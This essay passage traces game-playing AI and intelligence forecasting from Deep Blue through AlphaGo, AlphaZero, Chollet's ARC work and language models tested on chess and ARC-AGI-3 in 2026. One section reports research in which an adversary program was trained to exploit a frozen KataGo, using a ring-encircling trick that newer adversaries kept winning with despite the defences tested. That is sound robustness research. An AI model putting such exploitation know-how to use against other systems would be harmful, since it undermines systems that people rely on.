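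After Deep Blue's first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's prediction had been "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue could not answer questions as simple as whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate was. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won that match by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov lost the 1997 rematch, so chess no longer supported this argument. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and his broader point that abstraction helps people adapt to new tasks does not depend on who wins at chess.

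In 1996 Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes a later interview in which he said, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He objected that the machine explained nothing about how Kasparov understood a chessboard. That is a fair criticism of Deep Blue as psychology, but he had also given up his 1979 expectation that a winning program would show general intelligence.

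Many experts doubted until late that computers would beat the best chess players. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 panel that could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, as he admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997).

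People who extrapolated the programs' ratings made better forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did this in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). He later said he had predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, although some accounts say he wrote 2000. Deep Blue won in 1997, before either date.

A rough version of this forecast was possible in 1978. Levy's rating was about 2,360, so by his estimate Chess 4.7 rated about 2,150 at best. It needed some 650 more points to reach 2,800, roughly the level of the strongest human play. At 100 points per doubling, that takes 6.5 doublings, or 13 years if computers double in speed every two years. The forecast would have been 1991, six years too early but much closer than dismissing the idea as "science fiction".

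### What faster hardware left out

Moravec hoped to forecast general intelligence in the same way. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that human vision performs the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations on a million-point image every second. A standard research computer took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close the gap within a decade. In a later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote that with enough power "anything will fly", and expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

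In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy said there was no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He also proposed a test using existing computers. By Moravec's own figures, one needed only 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process an image fully, so if speed were all that was missing, Moravec should already have been able to demonstrate a program that saw correctly but slowly.

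This is a strong objection, because a slow machine delays an answer without making it wrong. Moravec's partial defence was that faster machines would let researchers try out many competing methods. Few people can develop a program if every trial takes two days. McCarthy accepted that the shortest route to artificial intelligence might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. But on this view speed helps people search for a method, and nobody can predict from a graph of computer speeds when they will find one.

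Chess programmers already had a method, minimax with alpha-beta pruning, that let faster computers search deeper, and deeper search reliably won more games. They also had a rating scale that showed how far they had to go. A faster computer would not have helped anyone write a program that could recognize when a form made no sense, and researchers had no agreed scale for measuring progress on that problem.

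Chess programmers also had access to better machines than most artificial intelligence researchers. Moravec explains in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that ordinary researchers worked with computers of about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, because money per project fell about as fast as computers improved. Companies lent their largest machines to chess programmers for the publicity. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) likewise finds that designers in chess and several other fields paid to increase their computing power faster than hardware improved. Chess strength was therefore a poor indicator of progress elsewhere, even if computing power was as important as Moravec believed.

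By 1998 Moravec had moved his forecast to a later date. He estimated that the retina does the work of a 1,000-MIPS computer. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which suggests 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. He expected cheap computers to reach this level in the 2020s, and machines to match people in every skill within about half a century.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

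IBM began the project that became Deep Blue in late 1989, the year Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in a two-game match. Deep Blue's chess chips were based on Belle's circuits, which could find all the legal moves in a position and evaluate it almost instantly. Moravec writes that Deep Blue had 256 of these chips in 1997, though its designers later gave the number as 480. An IBM parallel computer controlled the chips, which together examined about 200 million positions a second.

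Deep Blue looked an average of 14 single moves ahead. With 35 choices a turn, a search that deep would take more than 600,000 years without pruning. With pruning, and always examining the best moves first, it would take about 11 minutes. Tournament players have roughly three minutes per move, so Deep Blue also needed other ways to shorten the search, such as not searching the same position again when a different order of moves led to it.

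Deep Blue combined brute-force search with human chess knowledge. Grandmasters helped the team tune its evaluation function and the rules for which lines to search more deeply. McCarthy heard that it also discarded some moves deep in the search. It had large databases of openings and endings, so at the start of a game it often played moves that people had worked out in advance. Lighthill's remark that chess programs borrow human knowledge was still true of the strongest one.

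Deep Blue and Kasparov first played a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996. The machine won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then found its weaknesses, won three games and drew two, and took the match 4 to 2.

Kasparov writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that IBM doubled the machine's processing power for the rematch in May 1997. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth. Deep Blue therefore won the match by 3½ to 2½, nearly 30 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. One game decided the match, so the result is only weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, but it was enough to refute the sufficiency claim.

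Kasparov thought he saw signs of a mind in Deep Blue's play, and at times suspected that people were secretly giving it advice. Poe had correctly suspected secret human help in the Turk's case. Deep Blue's builders did not claim that it was intelligent. The contrast between their view and Kasparov's fits Turing's observation that people are less likely to call something intelligent once they know the rules of its behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether Deep Blue was intelligent.

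Moravec treated the result as support for his estimate of the brain's power. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's chess calculations, roughly one-thirtieth of his figure for a human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the match did little to test his estimate. If Deep Blue had needed only a tenth as much power, he could have said that Kasparov used one three-hundredth.

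### A sport or an experiment

In a review in *Science* a month after the match, McCarthy called it the result of a long engineering effort and "a major sporting event". He recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly used in genetics experiments. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies."

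He thought that programmers had neglected methods they would need for harder problems. People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each separately before considering how they interact. An early Soviet program could reject a move by analogy with one that had failed in a similar position, but by 1997 programs were rejecting the same moves millions of times each.

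McCarthy's example was chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they would divide the board into parts. If a board four times as wide offers four times as many moves, a perfectly ordered search eight single moves deep grows from 3 million lines to about 768 million. He wanted tournaments to limit computing severely, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to look for better ideas.

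McCarthy also wrote that computers playing at champion level did many millions of times as much computing as a human player. This seems to contradict Moravec, who estimated that Kasparov's brain had 30 times the power of Deep Blue. They were probably counting different things. A person consciously considers perhaps a hundred positions where Deep Blue considered billions, but recognising which positions deserve attention may take an enormous amount of unconscious work. If so, McCarthy's limited tournaments would have been harder for programmers than he suggested.

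Newborn defended the competitions as a way to test ideas, since programmers kept the good ones in the next generation of programs and dropped the bad ones. Levy remembers that rival programmers talked freely during games, and credits these exchanges with most of the steady improvement. This is a reasonable defence of competition as a way to engineer better chess programs, but it doesn't fully answer McCarthy. Tournaments reward whatever wins games on the available hardware, so a program built on an idea that would help with other problems may lose to one running on a faster chip.

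Deep Blue's hardware supports McCarthy. Its special chips gave it the equivalent of 3 million MIPS at chess, but Moravec put its general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS. Most of what made it a champion was no use for anything else, which counts against the transfer claim for those chips, though alpha-beta and the experience of building large parallel machines could still be useful elsewhere.

McDermott did not think Deep Blue was intelligent in general, but he said that denying that it thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The comparison is a good reply to people who insist that a machine must use human methods, but it gives no reason to expect Deep Blue to do anything other than play chess. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* (1998) summarises the logician Selmer Bringsjord's view that computers may regularly beat grandmasters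 but will never match their creators' intellects. Deep Blue's narrowness does not support that prediction, since it shows only what one machine could not do.

### Why chess was easier than a child's skills

By 1978 Moravec had noticed that the tasks people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and using common sense, were the hardest to automate. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and movement. People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

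His explanation was that evolution has spent a very long time improving the abilities animals need to survive. People use these abilities without effort, and so underestimate how difficult they are. Chess and formal proof are recent inventions, and people are bad at them compared with what a machine can achieve. Good had made much the same argument in 1962 with his lizard. The argument explains why researchers in the 1950s, who went by how difficult problems felt to people, misjudged which ones were hard.

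Moravec compared growing computer power to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, and chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, which the water had reached by 1998. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks.

But he put the retina's work at 1,000 MIPS and Deep Blue's at 3 million, so by his own estimates beating the chess champion took about 3,000 times as much computing as the first stage of seeing. Computers succeeded at chess early partly because companies paid for that much computing and programmers knew how to use it. A robot with Deep Blue's computing power would have had more than enough to imitate a retina, but in 1997 nobody could have written the rest of the program it needed to recognise a cup and pick it up, as a one-year-old can.

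## Go and programs that learn several games, 1997 to 2023

After Deep Blue won in 1997, people who wanted a harder test than chess turned to Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Go has fewer rules than chess, but ordinary club players could still beat the best programs.

### Why the chess method failed at Go

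Go offers far more moves than chess. David Levy, who had won the 1968 chess bet, notes in Huffington Post's *The Games Computers Play* that the first player has 361 possible opening moves in Go and 20 in chess. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, put the number of possible positions at about 10^172 for Go, compared with 10^45 for chess.

The lack of a good evaluation function was a bigger problem. Unlike chess pieces, Go stones are all alike, and a group is worth something only if it survives, which may depend on moves far in the future. Strong players often say that one side has "better shape", but Levy found that they couldn't explain this in terms a programmer could use. Without a usable score, a program gains little by searching deeper. According to computer-go.info, processors were still doubling in speed every two years in 2006, but this did not help the best Go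 programs.

From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered over a million US dollars for a program that could beat trainee professionals on equal terms. When its sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for games in which they started with 11 or more extra stones on the board.

Some people concluded that Go required something closer to human thought. According to Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002), the Go programmer David Fotland said that writing a strong Go program would teach people more about making computers think like humans than writing a strong chess program would. A *New York Times* reporter had gone further in 1997, applying the indicator claim to Go. He wrote that a human champion's defeat would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

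### When people expected a Go champion to lose

The reporter's 1997 article also contained the best-known Go forecast, by Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, who told him, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". According to the reporter's 2016 follow-up, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Hut's evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. This showed how weak the programs of 1997 were, but not how fast they would improve. Hut's forecast fitted the common assumption that a winning program would need something like human intuition, and that nobody was close to building it. In 2016 he admitted that he had been "way off".

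Other people in 1997 were less pessimistic. In *Re: Computers and games*, Finney (1997) reported that players on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave a computer about a 60 per cent chance of becoming Go champion before 2020. The players didn't have to say how this would happen. Finney mentioned only that computers would be much faster by then and programs better. A 60 per cent forecast of something that happens has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast.

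The programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1-dan, the level of a strong amateur. John Tromp, who played at about that level, thought their answers too optimistic. He bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. The weblog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* records that he won the deciding match in 2010 by 4 games to 0. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, he lost a rerun heavily to another program, Zen, in early 2012. Tromp was a strong amateur rather than a champion, and a program beat him little more than a year after the bet's deadline.

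Levy expected a Go program to reach world-champion strength in about 2035. He reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress unless they could extract knowledge from expert players. In 2016 he conceded he was wrong, because a program had learned to judge positions from examples without explanations.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, predicted in 2007 that brute force would produce a champion Go machine within ten years. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reports that he expected special hardware a million times as powerful as Deep Blue and better ways of pruning the search. Doubling computing power every two years from 1997 to 2017 gives a factor of only about 1,000, so much of the increase would have had to come from elsewhere. A champion Go program did appear within Hsu's ten years, but it did not use brute force.

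By then a different kind of search, Monte Carlo tree search, had appeared. In this method, a program plays random moves for both sides from a position until the game ends, and repeats this many times. In an example from Schaeffer and his co-authors, it wins 73 per cent of the random games after move A and 54 per cent of those after move B, so A looks better. The program then searches the promising moves more. It needs no evaluation function, because it can score finished games by the rules.

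Researchers developed this method for Go in 2006, and it quickly improved the programs. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone used it, told *Wired* that a machine might need "maybe ten years" to beat a top professional without extra stones, though he said he did not like making predictions. He was judging from programs that still needed a four-stone start, and his estimate did not allow for a new method. Schaeffer and colleagues thought that random play with a little added knowledge would eventually match the best humans, but gave no date.

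Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, disputes the common claim that Coulom's estimate was the expert consensus. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, who worked on poker programs, and Bowling said Go programs would overtake people within five years. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake people in four years, which was one year too early. As in chess, a forecast that extended a measured trend was more accurate than forecasts based on how hard the game looked.

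### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, combined tree search with neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe its two main parts, a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that scores positions. The team trained them as follows:

1. They trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from human games. It learned to predict the human player's next move correctly 57 per cent of the time.
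2. They made a copy of this network and improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, strengthening the choices that led to wins.
3. They had the improved copy play millions of games against itself, and trained the value network to predict the winner from a single position in each game.

During a game, AlphaGo searched by repeating a cycle. It followed the most promising moves down the tree to a new position, scored that position, and used the score to update every move on the path. A move's appeal was its average score so far plus a bonus, which was large if the policy network liked the move and shrank as the search tried it more often. A simplified version is:

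appeal = average score + c × (policy network's probability) / (1 + number of visits)

Suppose c is 5. Move A has an average score of 0.52, a probability of 0.40 and 39 visits, so its appeal is 0.52 plus a bonus of 0.05, or 0.57. Move B has an average score of 0.48, a probability of 0.20 and only 4 visits, so its appeal is 0.48 plus a bonus of 0.20, or 0.68. The program therefore examines B next. If B keeps scoring badly, its average and its bonus both fall, and the search goes back to A.

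AlphaGo scored a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out from there. After the search, it played the move it had visited most often. A high average from a few visits can be luck, which is why Schaeffer and his co-authors would trust 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials over 7 wins in 10.

The policy network did some of what Dreyfus had called "zeroing in", without anyone having written rules for it. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Computing power still mattered, and Brundage notes that in the AlphaGo team's tests, extra hardware alone raised the program from amateur to professional strength. For its October 2015 match against the European champion, Fan Hui, AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing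 strength of computer Go programs*.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0. It had already won 494 of 495 games against other programs, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Silver and Hassabis (2016) report in *AlphaGo* that Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, was still confident of beating the program. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move, to which AlphaGo replied badly. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

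AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play. The victory looked sudden mainly because programs passed through the professional range quickly.

The reporter who had called a Go victory a sign of real intelligence wrote in 2016, "That doesn't seem so true anymore." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained to him that AlphaGo recognised patterns only on Go boards and could not generalise even to a similar game with different rules. Like chess, Go had turned out not to require general intelligence, so a champion program refuted the claim that winning at Go was enough to show it.

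### General methods and narrow players

AlphaGo's developers had a better case for claiming that their methods would transfer to other problems. Silver and Hassabis stressed that the program used general learning techniques rather than hand-written rules. Brundage partly agreed, but pointed out that AlphaGo's search also used features its designers had chosen by hand, and that some of them knew Go well. He described the progress so far as "general approaches for building narrow systems".

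DeepMind's earlier work on Atari video games fits this description. Its program, the deep Q-network or DQN, received only the screen images and the score. A neural network estimated how many points would follow each possible action. The program then corrected that estimate using the points it received and its estimate a moment later, much as Samuel's checkers program had corrected one score by comparing it with a later one.

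In the fullest report, from 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games. It reached more than 75 per cent of a professional human tester's score on 29 of them. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. The team used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network from scratch each time, so the network that had learned *Breakout* could not play *Pong*.

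AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, took the same approach to board games. It dispensed with AlphaGo's human games, most of its hand-made features and its quick play-outs, and it combined the policy and value networks into one. DeepMind still gave it the rules. It learned by repeating a loop:

1. The program plays against itself, searching before each move.
2. It trains its network to predict which moves the search preferred and who won.
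3. It uses the improved network in the next round of games.

This works because searching usually gives a better answer than the network's first guess, so training the network to match the search's results improves it. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, in a match of 1,000 games, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also reached superhuman strength at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

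DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games. The learning method was general, at least across such games, but each resulting program could play only one game, as Deep Blue could play only chess.

AlphaZero was a counterexample to Lighthill's argument that chess programs do well only because people supply the knowledge. It found its own ways of judging positions, which Samuel's program never did. But it needed a perfect simulator of the game and an undisputed result at the end of each one. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself, which was possible because a computer can apply the rules almost instantly.

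MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, relaxed one of these requirements. AlphaZero used the rules to work out where each move in its search would lead, whereas MuZero learned to predict the rewards, promising moves and likely results that would follow. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. It still needed a great deal of practice in the real game and a separate network for each game.

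The method also worked outside games when researchers could turn a problem into a game. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) as a single-player game. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the previous best. This supports the transfer claim, though the problem had exact rules and a score that a computer could check.

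### What small changes and strange opponents revealed

A program's score is also weak evidence of how well it will cope when the game changes. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious tested this with *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. They trained a standard learning program called A3C on the ordinary game, then altered the game without letting it practise again. In one version they moved the paddle a little higher on the screen. A3C averaged less than one point in that version, while their own program, Schema Networks, averaged about 41.

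A person who can play *Breakout* would hardly notice that the paddle was higher. A3C had apparently learned responses to particular arrangements of the screen instead of anything like the idea of a paddle meeting a ball. Schema Networks' scores are less impressive than they look, because its designers assumed that another system had already picked out the objects on the screen. Training on many variations of a game can make an ordinary learning program less brittle, but somebody has to anticipate which variations will matter.

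Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in 2022 and 2023 that an unusual opponent could be enough to cause this problem in Go programs, which had seemed safer because the rules of Go never change. They targeted KataGo, a free program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero and far stronger than any human. They froze one version of it and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. When choosing its moves, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

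The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it easily. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help.

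The experiment was harsher than anything a human champion faces, because nobody can freeze a champion and practise against him millions of times. People have blind spots too, but a person who lost a ring of stones in this way would probably watch for the trick in the next game. The frozen KataGo could lose to it again and again because it did not learn from the games it played.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. One version of KataGo had trained on positions from the known attack, and another had trained in repeated rounds against new adversaries. For the third, the team replaced the usual kind of neural network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat the three versions in 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games respectively.

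These results show that a program can have a very high rating and still make a mistake that a beginner could learn to exploit, because the rating is an average over the opponents the program has met. They are not evidence that KataGo was weaker than people at Go as they normally play it.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that scores at a task are the wrong thing to measure. A developer can raise a score by building in more knowledge or by supplying more practice, and neither makes the program better at learning something new. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. For a single task, a much simplified version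 is:

efficiency = difficulty of what it had to work out for itself / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs learn a new board game and both reach a rating of 1,500, program A after 50 practice games and program B after 5,990. Efficiency here is the game's difficulty, D, divided by the sum of starting knowledge and experience. If the rules that both programs start with count as 10 units of knowledge and each practice game counts as one unit of experience, A's efficiency is D/60 and B's is D/6,000. They would have equal ratings in a tournament, but A learned 100 times as efficiently. If the rules then changed, A would be more likely to recover quickly.

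Suppose that A's programmer had secretly written in a strategy worth 5,940 units. A's total would then be 10 + 5,940 + 50 = 6,000, the same as B's, and A would have no advantage. This is why Chollet counts prior knowledge as well as practice.

Real comparisons are harder because prior knowledge is difficult to measure. DQN trained on each Atari game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, or 912 hours, while the human tester had practised for about two hours. On practice alone, the tester was about 456 times as efficient on games where their scores were equal. But the tester had also spent years learning about moving objects, ladders and keys, and had inherited abilities shaped by evolution. Nobody knows how many hours to add for that. Chollet's full formula measures knowledge by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general procedure can calculate that length.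 As a practical substitute, he made ARC, a set of grid puzzles that require little prior knowledge and come with only a few examples each. The interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a later version.

Another objection is that most forecasters weren't concerned with efficiency. A machine that could do any clerk's job after a thousand simulated years of office work would rate poorly on Chollet's definition, but it would still do the work that Simon predicted for machines. If practice is cheap and fast enough, an inefficient learner may even pick up a new job sooner than a person does.

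This objection is strong where developers can simulate the work, as with chess, but weaker in an office, where the forms change and each mistake affects a real customer. A test that gives a machine the same month of training as a new library assistant would limit its practice on the job, but developers could still have trained it on every printed cataloguing manual beforehand.

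## General-purpose models tested on games, 2020 to 2026

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next word or part of a word. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could write passable essays and short pieces of code without separate training for either. Unlike Deep Blue, early language models could do a wide range of tasks with some success, but they often lost at chess or tried to make illegal moves.

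### Why a model that writes essays can fail at chess

A conventional chess program keeps an exact record of the board and has the rules for legal moves built in. A language model works only from the text it is given, which it continues in a way that resembles the games it learned from. This works well in the opening, because players have repeated the same openings in thousands of published games. A dozen moves later the position is usually new, and the model has to work out where every piece stands from the list of moves. For example, White's bishop goes from c1 to g5 in a great many games, but the move is illegal while White's pawn is still on d2. Such a mistake matters more than a slightly wrong word in an essay, because a player who keeps making illegal moves forfeits the game.

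*SPIN-Bench* (2025) compared models at noughts and crosses, Connect Four and chess. The models made illegal moves more often as the games became more complicated, and at chess more models lost because of these moves.

Counts of illegal moves need care, because they depend on how the experimenters ask for a move and what help they give. *ChessArena* (2025) had language models play chess both with and without a list of the legal moves:

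| Model and style of play | Given the legal moves? | Unreadable answers | Illegal moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| o3, blindfold | No | 7.4% | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | No | 0% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
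| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

OpenAI's o3 failed to give a legal chess move more than half the time in standard play, but nearly all of these failures were answers in the wrong format. Only about 3 per cent of its readable moves were illegal. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model with extra chess training, always used the right format, but almost a third of its moves were illegal until the experimenters listed the legal ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts badly written moves as illegal. This mainly affects its results for Claude Opus, which gave invalid chess notation in 14.4 per cent of its answers, compared with less than 1 per cent for every other model in the study.

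Legal moves can still be bad ones. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested models against an opponent that picked its moves at random. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did best. Other models struggled to win more games than they lost. Against a proper chess engine, the strongest language model reached a rating of 758, about the level of an average player on Chess.com. Moravec had rated the best programs of 1956 at 800. (The two scales differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

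Yet reasoning models were already good at mathematics. OpenAI's o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in the AIME, a difficult American school competition, on the first attempt. Chess ratings understated the general ability of these models, having overstated Deep Blue's.

### Tournaments and long video games

In August 2025 Google's data-science platform Kaggle opened its Game Arena with a three-day chess knockout for eight language models. The models received the game as text, without tools or outside help checking their moves. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4.

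A knockout tournament shows which entrant was best on the day, but not whether any of them played well. A chess column in The Spectator called the quality of play "woeful". Google based its rankings on a separate competition in which every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches for each pair, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports 40 or more for the first rating list.

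In early 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena. In Werewolf, players talk to work out who is secretly a werewolf. Newell, Shaw and Simon had valued chess for having no dice or hidden cards, but Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* gives hidden information as a reason to include the new games, since a poker player must guess the opponents' cards and cope with luck.

Video games take thousands of actions, so the software around the model, called its harness, matters more. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a harness controls what the model sees and remembers, provides its tools and organises its planning. The same model can therefore get very different results with different harnesses.

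OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that gave it only images of the screen, beat the card game *Slay the Spire* by operating a computer, and solved the first stages of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. People outside OpenAI streamed or shared these runs, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of attempts or actions. *FireRed* is an old game with many published walkthroughs, so a model could finish it partly by recalling them.

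A randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2* is better evidence of learning, because the game came out after the model's training data ended. But it is a sequel to a well-documented game, so the training data could still have helped. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to avoid this problem by using games unlike anything the player has met before.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a set of games called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and they wait for the player to act, so quick reflexes don't help.

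The foundation scores a player by how many actions it needs, compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time:

1. For each completed level, divide the human number of actions by the player's number and square the result. An unfinished level scores zero.
2. Average the levels of a game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
3. Average the games.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. A model completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100, 25 and 6.25 per cent, and its score for the game is:

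(1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25) / 15 = 11.25 per cent

A model that matched the baseline on all three levels would have scored 40 per cent. A low score can mean that the model solved few levels or that it solved them inefficiently. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model can earn a little extra credit for beating the baseline, but this can't make up for levels it never finished.

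Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. The human baseline for each level is roughly the middle result among only the people who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring method makes an average well below 100 per cent likely.

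### Why 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are not a gain over time

The main scores on the hidden games rose quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5's score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both scores for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

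ARC Prize published the two Astra scores together. Both are for the same model, but the test setups differed in how much it could remember. The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model must rely on any notes it has written. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it grows too long to fit.

The Provider Adapter affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent under the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score.

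OpenAI had found the same effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games under the official harness, which also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history raised the score to 38.3 per cent. Many reports in September still compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the hidden games. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW pointed out that these figures come from different harnesses and admitted that it had made the comparison too.

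The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between Opus 5, which scored 30.16 per cent in July, and Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent in September. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at "high" effort, at which Astra scored 54.8 per cent. Comparisons with the March scores are slightly less exact because the foundation later rewrote its instructions to invite models to carry notes forward and did not retest earlier models, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, a copy of posts by ARC Prize. Still, the new wording is unlikely to explain most of the rise from half a per cent to over 60.

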